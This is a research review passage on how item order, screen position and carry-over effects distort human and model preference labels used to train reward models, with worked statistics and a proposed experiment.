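People can also reverse their preference depending on whether they evaluate two options together or one at a time. Hsee (1996) asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new; the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one ($24 versus $20), while those who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 versus $19).

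Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. Similarly, a rater may not notice that an explanation of the tides leaves out the sun until another response mentions it, whereas sloppy formatting is obvious. If so, completeness should matter more when raters choose between responses, and presentation should matter more when they score each response on its own.

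In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human scores from 1 to 7 for individual responses, and human comparisons of pairs of the same responses, in which raters could call the two equal. They then checked whether raters chose the response with the higher score. The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6 per cent of 500 pairs.

That figure overstates the conflict. The methods favoured opposite responses in 14.2 per cent of pairs. In another 45 per cent, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, as expected when a seven-point scale gives many responses the same score. When both methods produced a winner, they disagreed in about a third of pairs.

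Raters also disagree with one another when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority verdict of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 per cent agreement. By the same rule, agreement between scores and choices was 63.1 per cent. Switching from scores to choices therefore made about as much difference as switching to another rater. The change of method may still have altered some judgements, but the overall level of disagreement is not evidence that it did.

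Raters' explanations do not settle the matter either. The paper's summary describes a case in which raters gave denser responses higher scores but valued accuracy more when choosing, which would fit Hsee's account. But in a case the paper discusses in detail, raters who compared the two responses chose one for its density, while those who scored it marked it down for being dense.

Another experiment provides some evidence that the method matters. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 responses to each of 553 new prompts. When people chose between the selected responses and those of a reference model, the choice-trained model's selections won 45.1 per cent of the time and the score-trained model's won 39.2 per cent. When people gave scores instead, the two did almost equally well. Each win rate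 has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so this contrast is suggestive at best.

Scores and choices were much more consistent with each other in HelpSteer2-Preference, where the difference in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference. But raters could see both responses while scoring them and chose between them immediately afterwards, so they were evaluating jointly throughout. Someone who had just given the first response a 4 and the second a 3 would also find it awkward to prefer the second. Wang and colleagues also removed outlying judgements, which makes the data more consistent than individual raters were.

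Even so, the combined verdict favoured one response in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. A five-point scale hides small differences that a forced choice can reveal. Position also changes a score on that scale only if its effect is large enough to move the score by a whole point, whereas almost any small influence can decide a forced choice between near-equal responses.

### Model judges

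Developers increasingly use language models to make these comparisons, and the models' position effects are often larger than people's. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four model judges each saw 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to choose a winner. They chose the same position both times in 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Žatuchin (2026) reanalysed older models' choices between descriptions of products, films and research papers. Across 27 runs, position decided the choice for 8 to 84 per cent of items, with a median of 40 per cent.

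Other studies found milder position effects in model judges. Wedgwood and colleagues randomised positions before their model judges saw the responses, so their counts can show position bias in the models. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash chose the second response 53 and 52 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 61 per cent of the time. In PARIKSHA, GPT-4 was over 90 per cent consistent when the responses were swapped, as were the human raters. In PRISM-X, by contrast, GPT-4o strongly favoured the first position when simulating each participant. The real participants mildly favoured the response on the right, so a simulated rater can fail to reproduce even the direction of a position effect.

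As with people, position affects a model's choice most when the options are close in quality. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) reports that GPT-4 contradicted itself after a swap more often when it had given the two responses similar scores. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) show in *Fragile Preferences* that position sometimes overrides a real preference rather than just breaking a tie. They asked three models to choose between paint colours for a child's room. With randomness turned off, the models nearly always chose the same position, but repeated trials with randomness turned on revealed a significant preference for one colour in eight of twelve tests. The models also tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor.

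Order and context also affect model judges when they rank larger sets. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), model judges ranked five responses at once. A response's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9 to 22.4 per cent depending on its position; it would have been 20 per cent if position had no effect. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found that adding or removing irrelevant options significantly changed models' preferences, so Luce's axiom does not hold for models either.

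Model judges also give different results when they score responses separately than when they choose between them. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the response that a judge had rejected to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35 per cent of choices, but only 9 per cent of preferences inferred from separate scores. In another test, where both responses followed their formatting instructions equally well, the judges gave them the same score in 85 to 93 per cent of cases but called a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of direct comparisons. Hsee's dictionaries show that comparison can make an important quality easier to evaluate, but these results suggest it can also draw attention to a trivial difference.

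Model judges have one clear advantage over human raters if a developer sends each comparison as a separate request. The model has no access to earlier comparisons, so its judgements can't show carry-over effects or session drift. That advantage disappears if the developer puts several comparisons in one prompt or continues the same conversation, because the model can then read the earlier items and its own verdicts. Worked examples in the prompt can also influence every judgement in the same direction, much as shared guidelines can for human raters.

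## Repeated judgements by the same person in preference datasets

If a rater's judgement depends heavily on what came before, it should often change in a *retest*, where the same person judges the same responses again after a delay. Frequent changes could result from order and context effects, but also from lapses of attention or from responses so close in quality that the rater has no real preference.

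### The same comparisons three days apart

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of preference labels. The study tested whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored information about them. Raters compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, one with access to the rater's personal information and one without. Raters could mark either answer as much better or slightly better, or mark the two as about the same. Three days later, ten raters repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

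| First verdict | Comparisons | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 29 | 17 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 46 | 34 (73.9%) |
| All | 75 | 51 (68.0%) |

The overall figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, or more if some of the ten people were much steadier than others. Strong preferences should be more stable than mild ones, but the difference in stability is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Some of the 24 changed judgements may have shifted to "about the same" rather than reversed.

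Leaving ties aside, suppose a rater has a usual favourite in each pair and picks it with probability p on each occasion. The two verdicts then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If raters choose their usual favourite with the same probability on every pair, an agreement rate of 68 per cent implies a probability of 0.8, so a fifth of the labels go against that favourite. If raters are instead certain about 36 per cent of pairs and guess on the rest, agreement is again 68 per cent, but up to 32 per cent of labels could have gone the other way. Influences that vary between sessions, including the preceding items, cannot account for more than this share.

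The limit does not cover influences that stay the same across repeated judgements. If an answer appears on the right both times and the rater favours the right, the rater will repeat the verdict and look consistent. Shared guidelines have the same effect.

Researchers also cannot tell from the agreement rate what caused the changes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater affected only by random noise picks the usual favourite 80 per cent of the time (p = 0.8) when the score difference is 1.39 points. If the preceding item raises or lowers that difference by 0.3 points at random, the rater picks the usual favourite 84 per cent of the time after some items and 75 per cent after others. This is a substantial carry-over effect, but it lowers agreement between sessions only from 68 to 67.5 per cent, which is too small a change for a retest of ordinary size to detect.

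A retest also changes the context because the rater has already read both answers. In this study, the rater may no longer have needed the answer after three days.

Stability also depends on what raters are asked. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were, then rescored some pairs after a long delay with the responses in reverse order. Their scores were highly stable. Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than preference because raters do not have to decide which qualities matter most.

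### Similar items in PRISM and PluriHarms

Researchers can also look for repeated or similar items in existing datasets. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position* to support their argument that many preference labels do not record a preference. They draw on survey research going back to Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to political questions changed almost at random over time, apparently because these people had no opinion but answered anyway.

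One of their two datasets was PRISM. The other came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 raters scored the same 150 chatbot prompts. Raters imagined that the chatbot had given a helpful and accurate response and scored the harm from 0 to 100. They judged requests rather than responses, so these scores are only loosely comparable to preference labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent in PRISM, and 240 of 673 (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. One PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a very similar request in different words.

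Most of the inconsistent pairs are not repeats. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, none of them identical. Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of the pairs equivalent, and in each of the other four they expected one prompt to seem more harmful. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about pupils. In 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater scored the prompt they expected to seem more harmful more than 15 points higher, which a later analysis in the same paper counts as consistent.

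The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of cases and by more than 30 points in 17 per cent. But the two reactor prompts had different average scores, 80 and 65. Each rater saw the prompts in a separate random order, so that gap probably came from the wording rather than the order. Order could still explain some of the variation around those averages, but Ghafouri and colleagues did not examine this.

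In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt, but only 65 also had the same response. In the other cases, the rater gave different scores to different responses, which may simply mean they liked one better.

A robustness check in the appendix has the same problem on a larger scale. It uses the same similarity threshold but lists 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM instead of 683, and finds 55 per cent of them inconsistent. The paper does not explain the difference in numbers. Of the larger set, 26,582 pairs had a prompt similarity of exactly 1. The codebook that Kirk and colleagues published with PRISM lists 27,172 messages from participants, of which 26,673 were distinct, so at most 499 repeated an earlier message. Most of these 26,582 pairs are therefore probably different responses to a single message, which PRISM showed on the same screen so that participants could score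 some higher than others.

### The 44 identical cases

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. This left 44 cases, in which the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. They chose these cases because the scores differed, and the paper does not report how many identical items there were in total, including those with similar scores, so we cannot tell from them how often raters contradict themselves.

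Some of the 44 may not involve a second occasion either, because one model gave two responses at each later turn in PRISM, and these could be identical. One rater gave 100 and 50 to two copies of a reply in which the model said it was glad to have given useful tips on investing. Both copies answered the same message of thanks, and the reply is so specific that they probably came from a single turn in one conversation. If so, the rater gave different scores to two copies on the same screen. A position effect could explain the different scores, as could a habit of never giving two responses the same score.

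The three "Hello" scores must come from at least two turns, because PRISM never showed three responses from one model together, so the other responses on the screen may have differed. A plain greeting could seem better beside a clumsy one than beside a lively one, which would be a choice-set effect.

Ghafouri and colleagues instead classified "Hello" as a *non-attitude*, a response from someone with no underlying preference. They put 25 of the 44 cases in this category and another 14 under *constructed preferences*, which the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. They classified four as misunderstandings or lapses of attention, and the last as a genuine but unsettled view.

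The researchers made these classifications partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, ended up as non-attitudes. The researchers acknowledge that the categories are interpretations and that different mental processes could produce the same scores.

They also propose checking for position effects by swapping the two responses, as Watts and colleagues did, and call the share of verdicts that stay the same a rater's *order consistency*. The appendix defines this measure and recommends randomising the order of items for the most important datasets, but the paper reports no results for either. They could not have calculated order consistency from PRISM, which does not record where each response appeared on the screen, or from PluriHarms, whose raters did not compare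 responses.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

The paper's most prominent result is that removing highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of PluriHarms prompts. This analysis uses another measure of inconsistency, which does not involve similar pairs. The researchers grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores

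The random sets contained as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. But Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts at many levels of harm. A rater who distinguishes a mild privacy request from a serious one will have more varied scores than someone who gives both an 80, even if they would score each prompt the same way again.

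Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated small projects by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking their majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful and scores below 50 as not harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure of 18.7 per cent appears to combine these two results, which total 28 prompts. Removing the less consistent half accounts for 17 of them, or 11.3 per cent of all prompts. Removing a random half of the raters might also have changed some of those 17 verdicts, but the researchers do not report that comparison.

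The more consistent half also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The paper presents this as the shift caused by filtering, but it is the difference between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by only half as much, about 6.6 points. The gap between the two groups of raters is still sizeable, but it is not evidence that their judgements depended on order.

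### What public datasets record

A lagged regression, which predicts each judgement from the one before, is a more direct test of order effects than consistency is. It requires a record of who made each judgement and in what order, which several public datasets nearly provide.

Two of the datasets are from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMSYS (2023) released 33,000 conversations with votes from the site's first months. The site, by then called LMArena, released another 140,000 (LMArena, 2025).

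| Dataset | Judgements | Rater identity | Order or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 68,371 scores for responses | Yes | Time of each conversation and number of each turn; no screen positions |
| PluriHarms | 15,000 harm scores for prompts | Yes | Separate random order for each rater |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 33,000 votes between two responses | Yes | Time of each vote |
| Arena, 2025 | 140,000 votes between two responses | Session only | Place of each vote in the session |

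PluriHarms has the best design for a lagged regression, if the order in which each rater saw the prompts is available. Every prompt has 100 scores, so the average from the other 99 raters gives an excellent measure of how harmful it seems. With 149 transitions for each of 100 raters, the analysis could detect a carry-over coefficient as small as about 0.02, which is below the 0.030 found for good raters in the translation-scoring data. However, it would measure carry-over in harm scores, not in choices between responses.

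PRISM is closer to ordinary preference data. Its 1,396 raters held 8,011 conversations, which gives 6,615 pairs of consecutive conversations. Researchers could test whether people score opening responses lower after a conversation that began with strong models, using other people's scores to measure each model's strength. The test would use only opening responses because the rater's own scores determined which model continued the conversation. It would work best if the software chose the opening models at random. But raters also chose the topics, so an impressive first conversation might encourage someone to ask a harder question next, which could also lower the scores.

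Sorting each user's votes by time in the 2023 Arena data would show whether people avoid choosing the same side repeatedly. It would be harder to measure whether a strong response lowers the score of the next one, because users write their own prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a page about the 2025 data, notes that prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. Researchers therefore cannot compare how different people judged the same responses after seeing different earlier ones.

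The 2025 data have a further complication, because after each vote the site reveals the models' names, draws a new pair and gives both new models the winning response as part of the conversation. LMArena found that including votes after the first in a session, which make up about 30 per cent of the total, lowered the scores of all Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At least part of this change probably came from what the models wrote, rather than from a carry-over effect on the voters, because the two Gemini models that LMArena examined in detail did better in later votes when the previous winner was also a Gemini model.

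Privacy limits what some projects can record. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar site, run by the French government, that had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Visitors do not need an account, and the site keeps only short-term session identifiers, so researchers cannot follow a person from one session to another.

### An experiment on the preceding item

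No published study appears to have randomly varied what raters judged just before a preference comparison. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, shuffled the order of comparisons and avoided repeating an advertised product or company in consecutive questions. These are sensible precautions against carry-over, but they do not measure it.

A direct test would use a fixed set of target pairs, chosen because earlier raters were almost evenly split on them. Suppose one target prompt asks for an explanation of the tides. Response A compares the sea to water in a tilted basin, and response B describes the moon's gravity. Just before this pair, each rater would judge another pair, assigned at random from three kinds:

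- *Related.* The prompt asks why harbours have waves, and both responses describe water sloshing in a bath. They share A's idea but not its wording.
- *Repeated.* The prompt asks how earthquakes disturb lakes, and both responses contain A's sentence about the basin word for word.
- *Unrelated.* The prompt asks for a pasta recipe.

Both of the earlier responses should contain the shared material, so that the rater sees it whichever one they prefer. The three earlier pairs should be equally long, difficult and well written, so that tiredness and contrast affect all three conditions equally. The software should randomise which target response appears on the left. The response that shares material with the earlier pair should be the simpler one in half of the targets and the more technical one in the other half.

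The outcome is the share of raters who choose A. A higher share after the repeated pair than after the unrelated one would point to familiarity, and a lower share would point to irritation. Either result would support the hypothesis that a preference label partly reflects the rater's state of mind at the time. A similar shift after the related pair would mean that the shared idea is enough to cause the effect. To find out how long the effect lasts, researchers could put one, five or twenty unrelated comparisons between the earlier pair and the target.

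The effect is likely to be small, so the experiment must be large. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing A in two conditions, the number of independent judgements needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. For a shift from 50 to 52.5 per cent, the calculation is

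n = 7.85 × (0.2500 + 0.2494) / 0.025² ≈ 6,300

The three conditions together need about 18,900 judgements of target pairs. The number needed depends heavily on the size of the shift to be detected, from about 1,600 per condition for a shift of 5 percentage points to about 39,000 for 1 point.

Judgements by the same person are not fully independent. If each rater stays in one condition and judges m targets, researchers should multiply the required sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between one person's judgements. With 20 targets and a correlation of 0.05, the required sample size almost doubles, to about 12,300 per condition. Randomly assigning a condition for each target, so that every rater experiences all three, avoids most of this increase. Each target would then need its own shared wording, because repetition priming can last for many items and could otherwise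 affect later comparisons.

A design with fewer judgements can also test for the effect alone. Half the raters would first see wording from A, and the other half wording from B. If earlier exposure adds 2.5 percentage points to a response's share, 52.5 per cent of the first group would choose A, compared with 47.5 per cent of the second. Detecting that 5-point gap would take about 1,600 judgements per group, or 3,200 in total. Without an unrelated condition, however, researchers could not tell whether the two kinds of wording had equally strong effects.

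An academic project could run even the full version. With 20 targets per rater, it would need about 945 people, fewer than took part in PRISM's conversations. Each person would judge 40 pairs, which would take about 20 minutes to read if the responses are around 58 words long.

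## How order effects reach a trained model and what reduces them

A reward model receives no information about the rater's screen or the items the rater saw earlier, so order effects can reach it only through the labels. The damage depends largely on whether the effect always favours the same kind of text. A position effect can add half a point of false preference or almost none, depending on how the texts are arranged.

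### Adding a position term

Suppose that the response shown first gains b points and the other loses b, measured as a change in the difference between them. The Bradley-Terry model becomes

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + bx))

Here d is the true difference between the scores of A and B, and x is 1 when A comes first and −1 when B does. For example, two explanations of the tides might have d = 1, with b = 0.5. The usual reward model omits x, so it converts the share of raters who chose A directly into a difference in score.

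| Order of the two responses | Raters choosing A | Learned difference |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 81.8% | 1.50 |
| A first in three-quarters of comparisons | 76.9% | 1.20 |
| Random | 72.0% | 0.94 |
| B always first | 62.2% | 0.50 |

When response order is randomised, a bias of 0.5 log-odds toward the first response reduces A's learned advantage over B from 1 to 0.94. The logistic curve levels off near the top, so being shown first raises A's share of preferences by 8.7 percentage points, while being shown second lowers it by 10.9.

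This flattening cannot reverse a preference, since the better response still wins more than half the votes. It also shrinks differences fairly evenly, by 4 to 6 per cent for any true difference up to 3 points when b is 0.5. If b is 0.13, about the size of the gap in HelpSteer2-Preference, random order turns a true difference of 1 into a learned difference of 0.996.

### When a carry-over effect cancels

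A carry-over effect that adds k points to both responses leaves a comparison unchanged:

(s(A) + k) − (s(B) + k) = s(A) − s(B)

When a rater scores A separately, the score includes the shift k, and turning scores into pairs later does not remove it. If A followed a very poor answer that left the rater more generous (k = 0.4) and B followed an excellent one (k = −0.4), A scores 1.8 points higher than B instead of 1.

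A carry-over effect that changes how much the rater values a feature does not cancel, even in a direct comparison. Let a response's score be q + wL, where q is the quality of its content, L is its length in hundreds of words and w is the value the rater places on each extra hundred. If an earlier item changes w by Δw, the difference between A and B changes by

Δw × (L(A) − L(B))

This is zero only if the two responses are equally long. Suppose A is one point better overall but 100 words longer, and the rater has just read three pages of padding, so that Δw is −0.6. A's lead drops to 0.4 points, and its chance of being preferred from 73 to 60 per cent.

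Randomizing item order reduces the effect of earlier items, but less than randomizing position reduces position effects. Each response can come first half the time, so position effects in opposite directions balance, but nothing guarantees such a balance among earlier items. If half the raters reach the tides question after padding and half after something that leaves w unchanged, the learned difference is 0.69. If nearly every response in the queue is padded, nearly every rater will arrive impatient with length, whatever the order. The reward model will then learn a stronger preference for brevity than the same raters would have shown in a more varied queue.

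### How order becomes systematic

The translation scores analysed by Mathur and colleagues showed that extra raters cannot average out a carry-over effect if they all see the items in the same order. If that shared order is random, the shifts at least differ from pair to pair. The effect is more harmful when the order follows the thing being studied, such as the version of the language model. Suppose raters score 50 responses from an old version and then 50 from a new one, and their standards tighten by three points on average between the two halves. The new version will seem three points worse than it is, and a reward model trained on the scores will penalise whatever distinguishes its writing. Mixing the two versions within each session would prevent this. A general tightening of standards does not affect direct comparisons between versions, but a layout that always puts the new version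 on the right can still bias them.

### Models trained on labels from different screens

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether the design of a labelling task affects the models trained on its labels. They used tweets that raters had labelled for hateful or offensive content under five versions of the screen. For each version, they trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on three labels for each of 2,250 tweets. They repeated the training ten times and tested the models on 750 other tweets, using labels from all five versions.

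Accuracy differed only slightly between models trained on different versions. Models trained on the one-screen version, where raters answered both questions together, identified offensive tweets with 77.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.2 to 80.2 per cent for the other versions. These figures give equal weight to offensive and inoffensive tweets. For hate speech, accuracy ranged from 68.1 to 70.4 per cent.

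The predictions themselves differed more. On a scale corrected for chance agreement, the one-screen model's predictions about offensive language agreed with those of the other four models at an average of 0.71, while the other four agreed with one another at 0.88. For the raters' own majority labels, the figures were 0.65 and 0.72. The gap was therefore about twice as large in the predictions as in the labels. This would be expected if training averages out accidental disagreement between raters but keeps a consistent difference between screens.

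The result has two important weaknesses. First, the one-screen raters may have been unusual, since each version had its own raters and Kern and colleagues did not train two models on separate groups of raters who had used the same version. Second, the pattern did not appear for hate speech, where the one-screen model agreed with the others slightly more than the others agreed with one another.

A model that had learned the labelling patterns of one version of the task should do best on new labels from that version, but none did. Models that predicted offensive language scored worse on labels from raters who had judged offensiveness in a second pass through the tweets than on labels from raters who had judged it first. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as the cause, but they had not yet tested for order or fatigue effects, and models that predicted hate speech showed no matching difference.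 Their experiment is reasonable evidence that labelling conditions can affect a trained model, but much weaker evidence about the order of items, which they did not vary separately.

### How much label error a reward model can absorb

In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies, after swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" replies in 0 to 50 per cent of pairs. Wu then measured the average margin by which each model scored the chosen reply above the rejected one. The margin halved at 16 per cent of pairs swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and at 33 per cent for one with 2 billion.

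In the tides example with random order, a position effect of 0.5 lowers A's share from 73.1 to 72.0 per cent, the same drop as swapping 2.4 per cent of the labels at random would cause. When order is randomised, even a fairly large position effect should therefore do little harm to a reward model.

However, the usual test of a reward model may miss more serious damage. It measures how often the model picks the reply that raters preferred in pairs kept out of training. When Wu swapped 10 per cent of labels, this accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model stayed above 61 per cent with 30 per cent of labels swapped, although its margin had by then fallen by more than half. Its scores also came to depend more on length, with the correlation rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, when the labels contained no information about preference.

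Errors in close pairs did the most harm. Reversing the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the 30 per cent with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Order effects also change close comparisons most often, which is where reward models are most vulnerable to errors. But the experiment exaggerates the harm order effects would do, because Wu reversed every label in the close group, whereas a position effect of 0.5 would change only about one in eight labels between equally good responses.

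### An evaluator that learned to favour the first reply

A trained model can also develop its own position effect. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained a small evaluator on 50,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, randomly swapping the order within pairs. The evaluator reads a language model's internal activations for both replies and gives a positive score if it favours the first.

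An earlier version of the paper reported that the evaluator picked the human-preferred reply 95.2 per cent of the time, but that reply always came first in the test. When Kirin repeated the test on 8,552 pairs, accuracy was 94.9 per cent with the preferred reply first and 19.2 per cent with it second. In 75.8 per cent of pairs, the evaluator chose the first reply in both orders.

Kirin separated the effects of content and order by scoring each pair twice. If s(c, r) is the score with the chosen reply first and s(r, c) the score with the rejected reply first, then

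content part = ½ [s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order part = ½ [s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

A preference for the first reply raises both scores equally, so it cancels out of the content part but remains in the order part. The evaluator was right 64.7 per cent of the time when judged by the content part alone. The table shows the evaluator's results during training, with one row for each complete pass through the data.

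| Pass | Accuracy, preferred reply first | Accuracy, content part only | Average order part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The apparent peak at the second pass came entirely from the order part. The earlier version of the paper attributed it to a training schedule that happened to stop at the right time.

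The preferred reply came first in half of the evaluator's training examples and second in the other half, so any position effect in the human judgements was unrelated to the order in which the evaluator received the replies. The evaluator's position effect therefore did not come from the human raters. It appeared during training and then faded. So a position effect in a model judge is not evidence that the people who labelled its training data had one.

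A reward model that scores one response at a time cannot favour a response for coming first, because its input does not include the order in which raters saw the responses. Raters' position bias can still affect what the model learns if position correlates with another feature of the responses. For example, if long responses happened to come first more often and raters favoured the first response, the model would learn to favour length.

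### The rater-state hypothesis

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a carry-over effect that builds up over weeks of work instead of passing from one item to the next. Raters who have spent a long time with distressing material may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over those that move on to practical advice. The paper does not test this hypothesis.

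Its formal argument starts with a response pair that raters would normally split evenly. Suppose that a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, and that strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points. The overall share rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, from 50 to 53 per cent. A reward model that fits this share exactly will give the comforting response an extra

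ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12 points

Training the language model can then amplify the difference. Developers usually add a penalty that discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. With a penalty of strength λ, an ideal training procedure multiplies the odds of producing one response instead of the other by e^(Δr/λ), where Δr is the change in their reward difference. If λ is 0.1, an extra 0.12 points multiplies the odds by about 3.3. Training amplifies real differences in quality in the same way, so half a point would multiply the odds by almost 150. The bias would therefore matter most when the comforting and practical responses are otherwise about equally good.

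Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also distinguish a consistent shift in judgements from correlation between raters, since the two are easy to confuse. Averaging does not remove a consistent shift, even if raters judge independently. Shared working conditions also make raters' judgements more alike, so each new rater supplies less information. In their illustration, 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation does not make the average shift larger, but makes it harder to measure.

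Every number in this argument is illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate harmful content, not from people who compare chatbot responses, and no study has shown that strain changes preference labels in the predicted way. The paper's most direct prediction is that raters will prefer validating responses more strongly as they see more distressing material, but testing this requires records that only companies hold. The proposed pilot study would look for signs of the effect in the responses of publicly available models, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say it would test their measures, not the cause of the effect.

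The argument does identify a weakness in how developers check reward models. If the labels kept out of training come from the same raters under the same conditions, they contain the same shift, and a reward model that has learned the shift will score better on them. A shared item order or a fixed layout causes the same problem. Labels from different raters, collected in a different order, would be a better test.

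### Randomising the order for each rater

Giving each rater a separate random order is the easiest way to protect against carry-over. Suppose earlier items shift judgements by about 0.1 points in either direction. If fifteen raters share an order, their average for an item is still off by about 0.1 points. If each has a separate order, the typical error in the average falls to 0.1/√15, or 0.026 points. With two raters per item it falls only to 0.07, so the benefit for a single item is modest in most preference datasets. The benefit is larger for the reward model, because it is trained on thousands of items and the shifts are no longer tied to any particular kind of text.

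The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect, because no experiment with preference labels has compared shared and separate orders.

Showing each rater the items in a different order can make a project look worse, because it can lower agreement between raters. Gailit and colleagues point out that their raters shared no context, which may partly explain why they scored the same text differently. Raters who all see the same order can share a bias that raises their agreement, so a manager who chose between the two designs by agreement alone could easily pick the worse one.

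Randomising the order does not reduce the size of any shift in judgement, and it cannot remove shifts caused by the queue as a whole, such as impatience with padding. The turns of a conversation are also difficult to shuffle because each depends on the one before.

Kern and colleagues recommend varying the structure of the task too, since none of their five screens was clearly best. A project could show half its raters one layout and half another. This would stop the effects of a single layout from dominating both the training data and the test data, but the project would have to build and maintain several versions of the task.

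### Swapping the two responses

Showing a pair in both orders can remove a constant position effect as well as measure it. In the tides example, averaging the learned differences of 1.5 and 0.5 gives the true difference of 1, whereas pooling the votes underestimates it.

Swapping makes the most sense for model judges, which can evaluate the second order without remembering the first. When the evaluator's order effect was largest, a single random order would have given 57.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.7 per cent when Kirin scored both orders. Scoring both orders takes twice as much computation.

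Having human raters judge every pair twice doubles the labelling bill, and a rater who sees both orders may remember the first verdict. A cheaper alternative is to randomise the order, record it with each label, and estimate the position effect b along with the scores. Estimating a single b for the whole dataset requires no repeated pairs. The developer then leaves b out when scoring new responses. This works well if the position effect is similar across the dataset, and less well if it is much stronger for some raters or for long responses. Developers can check for such differences by repeating a small share of pairs in reverse order, as PARIKSHA did with a tenth of its pairs.

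Neither method affects carry-over. A rater who has become impatient with length will favour the shorter response on either side of the screen.

### Hidden repeats

Projects can also check raters' consistency by showing them the same comparison twice without telling them. Raters may not notice their own inconsistencies. In Wu's study, fifty people each chose the better of two chatbot responses in a series of comparisons and explained their choices. In four comparisons per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not object in 91 per cent of those cases.

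One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, then saw a different response that wrongly called Lucifer a planet and praised it as specific and accurate. Other people wrote explanations that fitted their original choice, and 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, so people who didn't object may still have noticed. Objecting was also harder because the page showed only one response and presented it as the participant's choice.

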